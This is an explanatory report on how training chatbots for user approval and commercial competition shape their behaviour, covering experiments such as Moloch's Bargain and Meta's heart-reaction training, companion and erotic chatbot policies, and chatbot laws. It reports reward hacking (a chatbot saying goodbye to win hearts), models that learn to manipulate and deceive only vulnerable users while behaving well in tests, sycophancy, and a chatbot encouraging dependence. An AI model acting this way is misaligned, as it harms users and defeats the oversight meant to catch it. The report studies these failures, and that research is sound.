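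Google competes more directly with ChatGPT for the general public. When it announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that the model would offer less flattery and more insight, and would tell people what they needed to hear. In the same announcement, it advertised Gemini's first place on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two anonymous answers people prefer. Much the same kind of approval had helped to produce flattery in OpenAI's models.

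## Experiments on training AI models for audience approval

Training on users' approval was only one possible cause of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. Researchers can isolate the effect of this training by comparing a model trained for approval with a copy that was not. Some have used simulated audiences for this, and Meta has used its own customers.

### The contests in *Moloch's Bargain*

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to write persuasively and stay faithful to the source.

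OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters from a collection that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. For each character, it compared two messages, wrote out the character's thoughts and picked a winner.

El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two pitches for the same product. If 12 of the 20 characters prefer the second, the researchers keep it, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discard the first. They then adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write the pitch they kept. Call the product description *a* and the winning text $m_y$, and let $\pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)$ be the probability that the model, with its current settings θ, writes that text. Training minimises

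$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the products. The loss shrinks as the winning texts become more probable. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a text is true, so if a pitch wins because it invents a feature, the model learns to write more pitches like it.

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 characters thought of the two messages. With $t_i$ for the thoughts of character *i*, the loss becomes

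$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TFB}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2),$$

and El and Zou set the weight λ to 1. A vote shows only which pitch won, while a comment may explain which part of it worked.

They tested the models on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o, a larger model, then checked the messages for signs of harm. In the table, a win-rate gain of 7.5 means that the trained model won 57.5 percent of its contests against the untrained one. The figures in brackets are relative changes in harm.

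| Model, task and harm | Win-rate gain, rejection fine-tuning / text feedback | Harm before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales: misrepresentation | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| Llama, sales: misrepresentation | 6.3 / 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Qwen, elections: disinformation | 2.4 / 3.0 | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
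| Llama, elections: disinformation | 4.2 / 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Qwen, elections: populism | 2.4 / 3.0 | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| Llama, elections: populism | 4.2 / 4.9 | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Qwen, social media: disinformation | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| Llama, social media: disinformation | 2.8 / 2.4 | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
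| Qwen, social media: unsafe encouragement | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| Llama, social media: unsafe encouragement | 2.8 / 2.4 | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Harm rose in nine of the ten rows. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another wrote that a bombing in Pakistan had killed 80 people, but the article said at least 78.

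### How far the harm figures can be trusted

The abstract of El and Zou's paper pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method. It puts a 6.3 percent increase in sales beside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the first comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. The version that gained 6.3 points became only 5.7 percent more deceptive. The "increase in sales" is a win rate in a forced choice, since the simulated customers had to buy one of two products. For elections, the abstract puts Llama's gain of 4.9 points beside increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen, which gained 2.4 points. Only the social media figures all come from the same trained model. El and Zou kept these pairings in the abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML.

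Many of the percentages look large because the harms were rare to begin with. Llama's 39.8 percent rise in unsafe encouragement amounts to about four extra posts in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen's rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much less likely to be chance. But GPT-4o counted a post as disinformation if it contained any figure missing from the source, so the category includes careless errors as well as lies. "Populism" meant phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which an honest candidate might use.

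The evidence is mixed on whether the models gained approval by becoming more harmful, as the word "bargain" implies. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won almost no extra customers. Llama's posts became more popular and contained fewer invented figures. El and Zou report strong correlations between gains and harms in eight of the ten cases, but each correlation rests on at most three data points, because there were only two trained versions of each model and one untrained version.

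They also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini playing the audience from demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income, and city or country) instead of characters' life stories. The models won about as much approval as before, or more, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons, compared with 18 of 20 for the first audience. On average, unsafe encouragement fell slightly and election disinformation did not change, so what a model learns to do for approval evidently depends on the audience. The most reliable findings are the increases in misrepresentation and populism, which occurred for both models under both methods with both audiences.

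El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of Llama's sales pitches to see whether real people would agree with the simulated ones. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation. This supports the simulated win rates for sales but is weak evidence about elections or social media, and it did not test whether buyers would punish a false claim. A customer whose silicone case turns out to be plastic can return it and leave a bad review, but the simulation had no equivalent of returns or reviews.

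Finally, no company in the experiment had a rival that could respond to it, unlike the broadcasters in the two-firm game. The experiment tests what a model learns when approval is its only reward. Companies that train chatbots usually combine approval with other signals, which might prevent the harm.

### Meta's test with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such a combination at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward signal alongside signals for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, which was zero, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety were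 fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28 percent rise in such a rare reaction means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 percent to almost 19 percent. The helpfulness score came from a model trained on expert raters' preferences, so users may not have noticed the whole decline. Safety scores also fell, by about the same amount in both versions.

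The version with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. When one person typed gibberish several times, it wished them a fantastic day and repeatedly said goodbye. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

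Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is almost the reverse of HH, the ChatGPT version that tried too hard to keep people talking. The choice of engagement measure matters because a company that rewards approval may get a chatbot that ends conversations warmly, while one that rewards time spent may get one that prolongs them.

Hearts conflicted more directly with the company's content standards. People rarely give hearts to refusals, so the prediction model sometimes gave low scores to replies that had rightly refused a request. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety signal to compensate. The prediction model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship advice and companionship.

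Meta's researchers chose hearts partly because they correlate with continued use. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. The correlation may exist because people who already liked the chatbot were more inclined both to leave hearts and to come back.

### When only a few users are vulnerable

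Averages over millions of messages can hide serious harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

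Suppose a company tests a model that manipulates only vulnerable users on 1,000 random conversations. About 20 will be with vulnerable users, so even if the model manipulates every one of them, it will behave well in about 98 percent of conversations. If manipulated users also give more approval, an A/B test will favour this model over an honest one. Critics and regulators could watch whatever a network broadcast, but they would rarely see these conversations. The researchers designed the study's simulated users to be gullible, so the study shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in commercial chatbots.

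### Why people approve of flattery

A 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues gives reason to doubt that people approve mainly of answers that are good for them. If they did, training on approval would be less of a problem. The researchers compared how often AI models and people endorsed what somebody had done. The Decoder reports that even the least sycophantic model did so far more often than people. In one case, somebody asked whether it had been acceptable to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

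The researchers then ran experiments on how such answers affect people in a conflict with someone else. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that people who used a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict than those who used a non-sycophantic one. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. The effects held across a broad population, not only among people who were vulnerable or new to the technology. One possible reason for these effects is that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often.

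The researchers controlled which kind of model people used, so the difference in attitudes is good evidence that the kind of model caused it. But they measured people's intentions, and someone who feels justified on the day of an argument may still apologise a week later. OpenAI's A/B test of HH is better evidence of whether people actually return to a flattering chatbot, although HH differed from the alternatives in other ways too.

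Some of the harm falls on people who aren't using the chatbot. A friend who never gets an apology from the user cannot click thumbs down, so the company's feedback shows only a satisfied customer. This is an externality like the one Hamilton found in violent television.

### Heavy use and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied what happens to people who use a chatbot heavily. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) combined a survey, an automated analysis of more than three million conversations and a month-long trial.

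The survey received 4,076 responses in November 2024, including 1,743 from some of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Only a minority of both the heavy users and the other respondents considered ChatGPT a friend. The heavy users said they would be slightly more distressed than the others if its voice or personality changed, a mild early sign of the protests over GPT-4o. People chose whether to answer, so the results may not represent users in general.

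Software searched the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users for signs of emotional involvement, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most users showed any given sign rarely or never, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that emotional dependence was a minor problem.

For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who finished had been randomly assigned to nine groups, each combining one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with one of three kinds of task (personal conversations, practical ones or a free choice). By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised less. The trial had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT,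 so these changes might have happened anyway.

The people who spent the most time with ChatGPT reported more emotional dependence, more problematic use and less contact with others. Heavy use may be harmful, or people who are already struggling may use chatbots more. The trial offers some support for the second explanation, because participants who were lonelier at the start showed more signs of emotional involvement in their conversations. Both could be true if loneliness leads to heavy use, which then makes people lonelier.

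Random assignment could have helped separate these explanations, but the trial assigned only the version and the task, and participants chose how long to talk. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the full account of the trial, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Phang and colleagues report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjustment for time spent. That adjustment weakens the comparison, because the version people got may have influenced how long they talked. The most common condition among the top tenth of users was the engaging voice with a free choice of task, which fits the idea that a more engaging design leads some people to talk longer. This is only weak evidence, because that tenth contained about 98 people.

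A company has reason to look separately at its heaviest users, whether heavy use causes these problems or is a sign of them. Their return visits count as success under a target for daily users.

### Rewarding honesty along with success

Several of these experiments suggest ways to keep approval from overriding a standard. The simplest is to give approval less weight. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3, Meta's chatbot's gain in hearts was about a third as large, its loss of helpfulness was a quarter as large, and it did not fall into repeated goodbyes. Han and colleagues also propose, but had not tested, counting hearts only when a reply scores well on helpfulness, which would make helpfulness a requirement instead of something the model can trade for hearts.

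*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports more encouraging results from models trained to change people's beliefs. When the reward depended only on how far beliefs moved, misaligned behaviour increased substantially, because the reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion. The researchers then gave the model explicit guidance on strategy, started from a stronger model, and used a reward that also took account of how it persuaded. Together, these changes made models, including smaller ones, both better behaved and more persuasive.

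If that result carried over to chatbots, a company could keep its rules on honesty without losing users to a less scrupulous rival, and the temptation in the two-firm game would largely disappear. This is uncertain, because the guidance and the stronger starting model may account for much of the extra persuasiveness, and a rival could adopt those while leaving out the reward for honesty. Persuasion also differs from engagement, because a model has to change people's minds to persuade them, whereas a flattering chatbot keeps them coming back by agreeing with what they already think.

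A company can also forbid some kinds of training. El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers adapt its models. OpenAI's checks rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks, in which the model would learn to win customers and likes.

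## Erotic and companion chatbots: how rivals affect each other's rules

When Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions, the largest gains came in role-play, relationship advice and companionship, so a company that wants more engagement has a motive to relax its rules on these subjects. They are also the closest AI equivalent of what the film and television codes restricted. If AI companies respond to each other as the broadcast networks did to cable, one company's decision to allow sexual or romantic content should lead others to allow it too.

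OpenAI offers a general-purpose assistant, and Meta offers one along with chatbots that play characters. Replika and Character.AI specialise in companions. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which is also available on his social network, X. Since 2021 these companies have both loosened and tightened their rules.

| Date | Change | Rivals beforehand | Stated reason or trigger | What followed |
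|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | OpenAI bars developers from using its models for adult content | No rival move known | Users' emotional attachment to chatbots | Plan to allow erotica, October 2025 |
| February 2023 | Replika removes erotic role-play | OpenAI's ban | Could not make it safe for everyone | Restored for existing users in March |
| May 2024 | OpenAI says it is exploring sexual content for adults | Companion apps already popular | Users should have control within the law | Announcement in October 2025 |
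| October 2024 | Character.AI restricts sexual chats with minors | No rival move known | A lawsuit filed the same day | Stricter rule a year later |
| July 2025 | xAI launches the sexualised companion Ani | ChatGPT far more popular | Staff describe a drive for usage | No reversal known |
| August 2025 | Meta deletes a rule allowing romantic chats with children | No rival move known | Reporters' questions | Teenagers lose access to AI characters, January 2026 |
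| October 2025 | OpenAI announces erotica for adults | Ani, three months earlier | "Treat adult users like adults" | Shelved, March 2026 |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | New parental controls at OpenAI and Meta | Press reports and regulators' questions | No reversal known |
| January 2026 | xAI restricts sexualised edits of real people's photos | Most rivals already stricter | Public outcry and investigations | Gaps remained in the United States |
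| March 2026 | OpenAI shelves adult mode | Grok scandal; Anthropic competing for businesses | Need for long-term research | Still not launched in December 2026 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Restrictions at Character.AI and Meta | Teenagers' safety | Critical test results in October |

### OpenAI's ban and Replika's partial retreat

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI let other companies build products on its language model. One of these products was Replika, whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's researchers became worried when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the model and found that it sometimes answered questions about suicide and eating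 disorders in disturbing detail. Some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content.

In an essay that appears in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, traces the ban to a different customer, which ran a text-based role-playing game. One analysis found that more than 30 percent of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". Some involved children, and sometimes the AI introduced the sexual material itself. The description fits AI Dungeon. OpenAI warned the game's developer, Latitude, in 2021, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Latitude promised changes but said it would keep supporting consensual adult content.

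Neither account mentions a rival. OpenAI could impose the rule because developers needed its model, much as film producers had needed the studios' cinemas. But Replika kept operating without OpenAI and still offered erotic role-play in early 2023, so the rule moved some of this material elsewhere instead of ending it.

Replika then removed the feature itself. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man who considered himself married to his chatbot, Lily Rose, until it began rebuffing him one day in February. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told reporters that the company did not yet know how to make unfiltered conversations safe for everyone. Italy's data protection authority had acted against the app early that month, and users complained that Replika's advertisements had promised them erotic chat, as The Decoder reported. In March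 Replika restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before February. Two years later OpenAI made a similar concession when it let paying customers keep GPT-4o.

### xAI's companions and OpenAI's announcement

Grok was dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps when Musk returned to xAI from government in May 2025. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. In meeting after meeting, Musk promoted "user active seconds", a measure of the time people spent talking to Grok. The company had once told reviewers to skip sexual material so that the model would not learn from it. By the summer, one team was regularly training Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

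In July 2025 xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion. Her instructions were to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Another companion's instructions called for a connection that left people "wanting more right now". For most of that year xAI had two or three people working on AI safety, while OpenAI had dozens on similar teams. xAI was a newcomer with customers to win, like the newest garages in New York's emissions tests.

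OpenAI seemed at first to want to distinguish itself from xAI. On a podcast in August, Sam Altman said the company had resisted products that would raise revenue but conflict with its mission. His example was that it had not "put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet". Two months later he announced "erotica for verified adults". *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) cites a count of about 29 million active users of chatbots made for romance or sex. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought OpenAI had seen "a strong demand signal from users" (Fortune, 2025).

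The timing fits a response to xAI, but OpenAI's interest in erotica began earlier. In May 2024, more than a year before Ani, Michigan Public (2024) reported that OpenAI was exploring whether it could responsibly allow erotica. Joanne Jang, who helped write the first Model Spec, said the company wanted people to have "maximum control" as long as they did not break the law or violate other people's rights. Competition probably made the idea more attractive in October 2025, the month of the "Code Orange" message about competitive pressure. The evidence that xAI in particular prompted it is weaker than the evidence that cable prompted *NYPD Blue*.

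### The Grok scandal

In December 2025 xAI added Grok's image-editing tools to X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph. People used them to put real women in sexual poses or tiny bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that something like this could happen.

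California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. xAI first limited image generation to paying customers, then announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the change covered every user on X. But SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) noted that the change applied only where such images were illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make them in the separate Grok app. In March, according to Netflix Junkie's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards* (2026), Musk announced that the image tool would follow the standards of R-rated films.

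Grok gained downloads during the scandal. Its daily average from 1 to 19 January was 72 percent higher than in the same part of December, and the app entered Apple's top ten. Musk was promoting a new model at the time, so it is unclear how many people came for the images. xAI might still have lost users under a complete ban. Civitai, a site for AI-generated art, blocked deepfakes of real people in 2025 under pressure from card companies and a new law, and its engagement fell.

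### Why OpenAI shelved adult mode

Altman's October post surprised OpenAI employees. It came hours after the company introduced a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing and AI. Altman promised adult mode for December, but OpenAI later moved it to the first quarter of 2026. The plan covered only text, which an OpenAI spokesperson called "smut" rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

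When OpenAI briefed the council in January, its members unanimously opposed the plan. They feared that erotic chats would foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would gain access. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, adds that OpenAI told the council it intended to go ahead anyway.

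The plan also depended on age prediction software, which estimates a user's age from signals such as conversation topics, hours of activity and the age of the account. At one point it misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would have let about 12 million of them past the age check. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10 percent of users, but that figure may also count adults misclassified as minors.

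OpenAI could catch more minors by treating users of uncertain age as minors, but it would also restrict more adults. Suppose it had 100 million minors and 800 million adults as users, and a stricter setting cut the share of minors it missed from 12 to 3 percent but misclassified 10 percent of adults. The setting would keep out 9 million more minors, and 80 million adults would have to prove their age or accept the teenage version. Some might leave for a chatbot that didn't ask. Competition can therefore weaken an age limit by encouraging a looser setting, even if the written limit stays at 18.

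OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers added such material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Employees worried about compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme content. At about this time, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy and had opposed the plan. According to TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will 'be able to safely relax'*, OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her opposition, and she denied the allegation behind it.

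In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, this time without a new date, but said it still believed in "treating adults like adults", Futurism reported. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely and wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment first. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that people inside the company had discussed scrapping it entirely.

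Investors' objections may have been decisive. Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that the Grok scandal had frightened them. xAI's looser rules, which may have encouraged OpenAI's plan in 2025, thus helped to end it in 2026.

Competition for business customers also favoured restraint. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) links the decision to OpenAI's pursuit of these customers, for whom Anthropic was a growing rival. Companies buying software for their staff have little use for an erotic chatbot and may dislike the association. They resemble the advertisers who once wanted television to be acceptable to everybody.

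In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests and that adult mode had no launch date. OpenAI had not launched the mode by early December.

### Rules for minors at Meta and Character.AI

Meta's internal chatbot rules, more than 200 pages long, set out what chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should accept during training. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that these rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although they barred descriptions of children under 13 as sexually desirable (carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). Meta deleted the passages after the reporters asked about them. A spokesman called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", but the document recorded that Meta's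 legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

Meta therefore described one standard to the public while its trainers used a looser one. Without an earlier version of the document, it is impossible to tell whether Meta relaxed its rules to compete or wrote them loosely from the start.

In October 2024, Character.AI introduced limits on sexual conversations with minors on the same day that the family of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, it announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters from 25 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the ban followed several lawsuits. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company cited news reports and questions from regulators about the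 effects of open-ended chats "even when content controls work perfectly".

The ban affected about 10 percent of Character.AI's 20 million users, a large loss for a company whose business depends on companionship. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, hoped it would raise "the bar for everybody else". Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters two months later, but Fortune (2026) attributes Meta's restrictions to the pressure that followed the Reuters report, including a Federal Trade Commission inquiry that covered Meta and six other companies. The firms that tightened their rules at about the same time may all have been responding to the same threat, so the timing is weak evidence that they were copying each other.

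### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version of ChatGPT for users who give an age from 13 to 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. Adults placed there by mistake can leave by verifying their age. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that parental alerts failed. Common Sense Media's full report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), also covers tests of age prediction and companion-like behaviour.

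Testers posing as young adolescents used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age but never moved an account to the teenage version. The test used too few accounts to give an error rate, and the software may need more than a week to identify a minor. Still, a teenager who lies about their age at sign-up may get the adult version for some time, which would matter much more if that version included erotica.

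The testers also put 168 prompts about relationships and growing up to accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after the launch. Most answers were functionally the same. ChatGPT refused explicit requests for romance both times. But when a tester said friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as if it were the tester's partner. OpenAI had just tightened its written rules against this kind of friendliness, but the change apparently had little effect on the model.

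ChatGPT also asked for feedback during conversations about serious mental health problems. In one, a tester said they had not slept for four days and were hearing voices, and ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two responses they preferred. An hour into another, about disordered eating, it asked for a rating on the App Store.

Psychiatrists thought 201 prompts called for crisis resources. The share of answers to those prompts that named a crisis hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent, while the share that suggested involving a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. The institute ran the two rounds weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model could account for the difference. OpenAI told the institute that parental alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and child link their accounts. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others for longer.

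*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who said the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. Common Sense Media rated it "unacceptable" overall, the same rating it had given Grok in January in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which criticised Grok's age checks and content moderation. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play with teenagers, but a parent who looked only at the overall ratings would see no difference between the two, so ratings like these give a company little reward for being stricter than its worst rival.

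### Competition, scandal and slow imitation

Companies changed their rules fastest after scandals and lawsuits. Character.AI tightened its rules on the day of a lawsuit, Meta within weeks of the reporters' questions, and xAI about two weeks after the flood of images began. xAI, which had the most to gain from attention, tightened its rules least.

Competition better explains the moves towards looser rules. Employees have said that xAI relaxed its standards to increase usage, and Altman reportedly suggested that erotica would help OpenAI's growth and revenue. But OpenAI, the most prominent test of whether a large rival would follow xAI, never released the feature. Tracey Follows, a futurist quoted by Axios, expects most big companies to stay away and smaller, less corporate firms to meet the demand. If so, the market would divide much as television did.

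### Whether adults may choose

Altman also defended erotica on principle. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports his argument that letting adults use AI as they wish, as long as they don't harm others, is part of OpenAI's mission. He compares the policy to R-rated films. The argument is stronger than the revenue motive behind it might suggest. Erotic fiction is legal, and a private text conversation need not involve anybody else. One AI Dungeon player said the game had revealed "aspects of my psyche that I never realized existed". A company that refuses a lawful subject to hundreds of millions of adults imposes its own taste on them, and the Hays Code's bans on homosexuality and interracial romance show how harmful that can be.

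The principle does not justify the Grok images, because the women in them had not consented. It also requires a company to know which users are adults.

Adler replies that OpenAI's concern in 2021 was "the intensity of users' emotional attachments to chatbots", not erotica itself. 404 Media reports that Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, also worries more about romantic relationships with AI than about erotica, because such relationships leave people vulnerable to the company that runs the chatbot. Unlike a novel, a companion adapts to its user, and its maker can profit from the user's attachment or change the companion overnight, as Replika did. Someone who freely chose to start talking to Ani did not necessarily agree to a character written to act jealous so that they would keep talking.

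The risk of dependence is a strong objection to Ani but a weaker one to erotica in general. People became deeply attached to GPT-4o while OpenAI still restricted sexual content, so banning erotica does not prevent dependence, and a short erotic story may create less of it than months of affectionate conversation. The objection supports limits on the methods companies use to keep people using any chatbot, whatever they talk about with it.

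Adults also need to know the risks they are accepting. Adler wants AI companies to publish regular figures on mental health, perhaps every quarter, as social networks do for other safety problems. In October 2025 OpenAI released estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, but it gave no earlier figures for comparison, so nobody outside the company could check Altman's claim that it had mitigated the problem.

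## What holds AI companies to their standards now

Scandals and lawsuits have made AI companies tighten their rules quickly, but usually after somebody has come to harm. In 1999, Campbell compared media industries to find more dependable supports for self-regulation. She identified five factors: the industry's incentives, the government's ability to regulate, whether anyone can measure compliance, public participation and the industry's structure. She then applied them to two new areas, digital television's duties to the public and internet privacy, and concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to succeed in either. Because she drew the factors from the histories of a few industries, they can't predict what AI companies will do, but they suggest where self-regulation may be weak.

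### Laws on how chatbots behave

Television stations all needed a federal licence, but no American agency licenses chatbots. Congress had also passed no law on chatbots by August 2026, so most of the legal pressure comes from the states. In 2026, 34 states considered about 100 chatbot bills, and 16 of the bills had become law by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature. Ten of the new laws include provisions for minors.

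| Measure | What it does | How far it reaches chatbot behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| New York law, 2025 | Companion chatbots' operators must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts | Directly, but only in a crisis |
| California's SB 243, 2025 | Requires a suicide protocol, bans sexually explicit material for known minors, and requires break reminders for minors every three hours | Directly, mostly for minors |
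| Typical state bill, 2026 | Requires disclosure that the chatbot is not human, crisis referrals and reports; bars posing as a licensed professional; adds limits for minors | Directly, but hardly touches flattery of adults |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, 2025 | Orders seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children | Gathers information, sets no rule |
| EU AI Act, transparency duty | Requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI | Disclosure only |
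| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | Lets the European Commission evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their makers | Reaches the model, but has no specific rule on flattery |

Several states copied California's law, including its weaknesses. The industry had won exemptions in that law for smart speakers and video games, and many advocacy groups withdrew their support for the bill. JCOTS notes that no technical agency exists to define terms such as "reasonable efforts," and that the attorneys general who would enforce these laws often lack resources.

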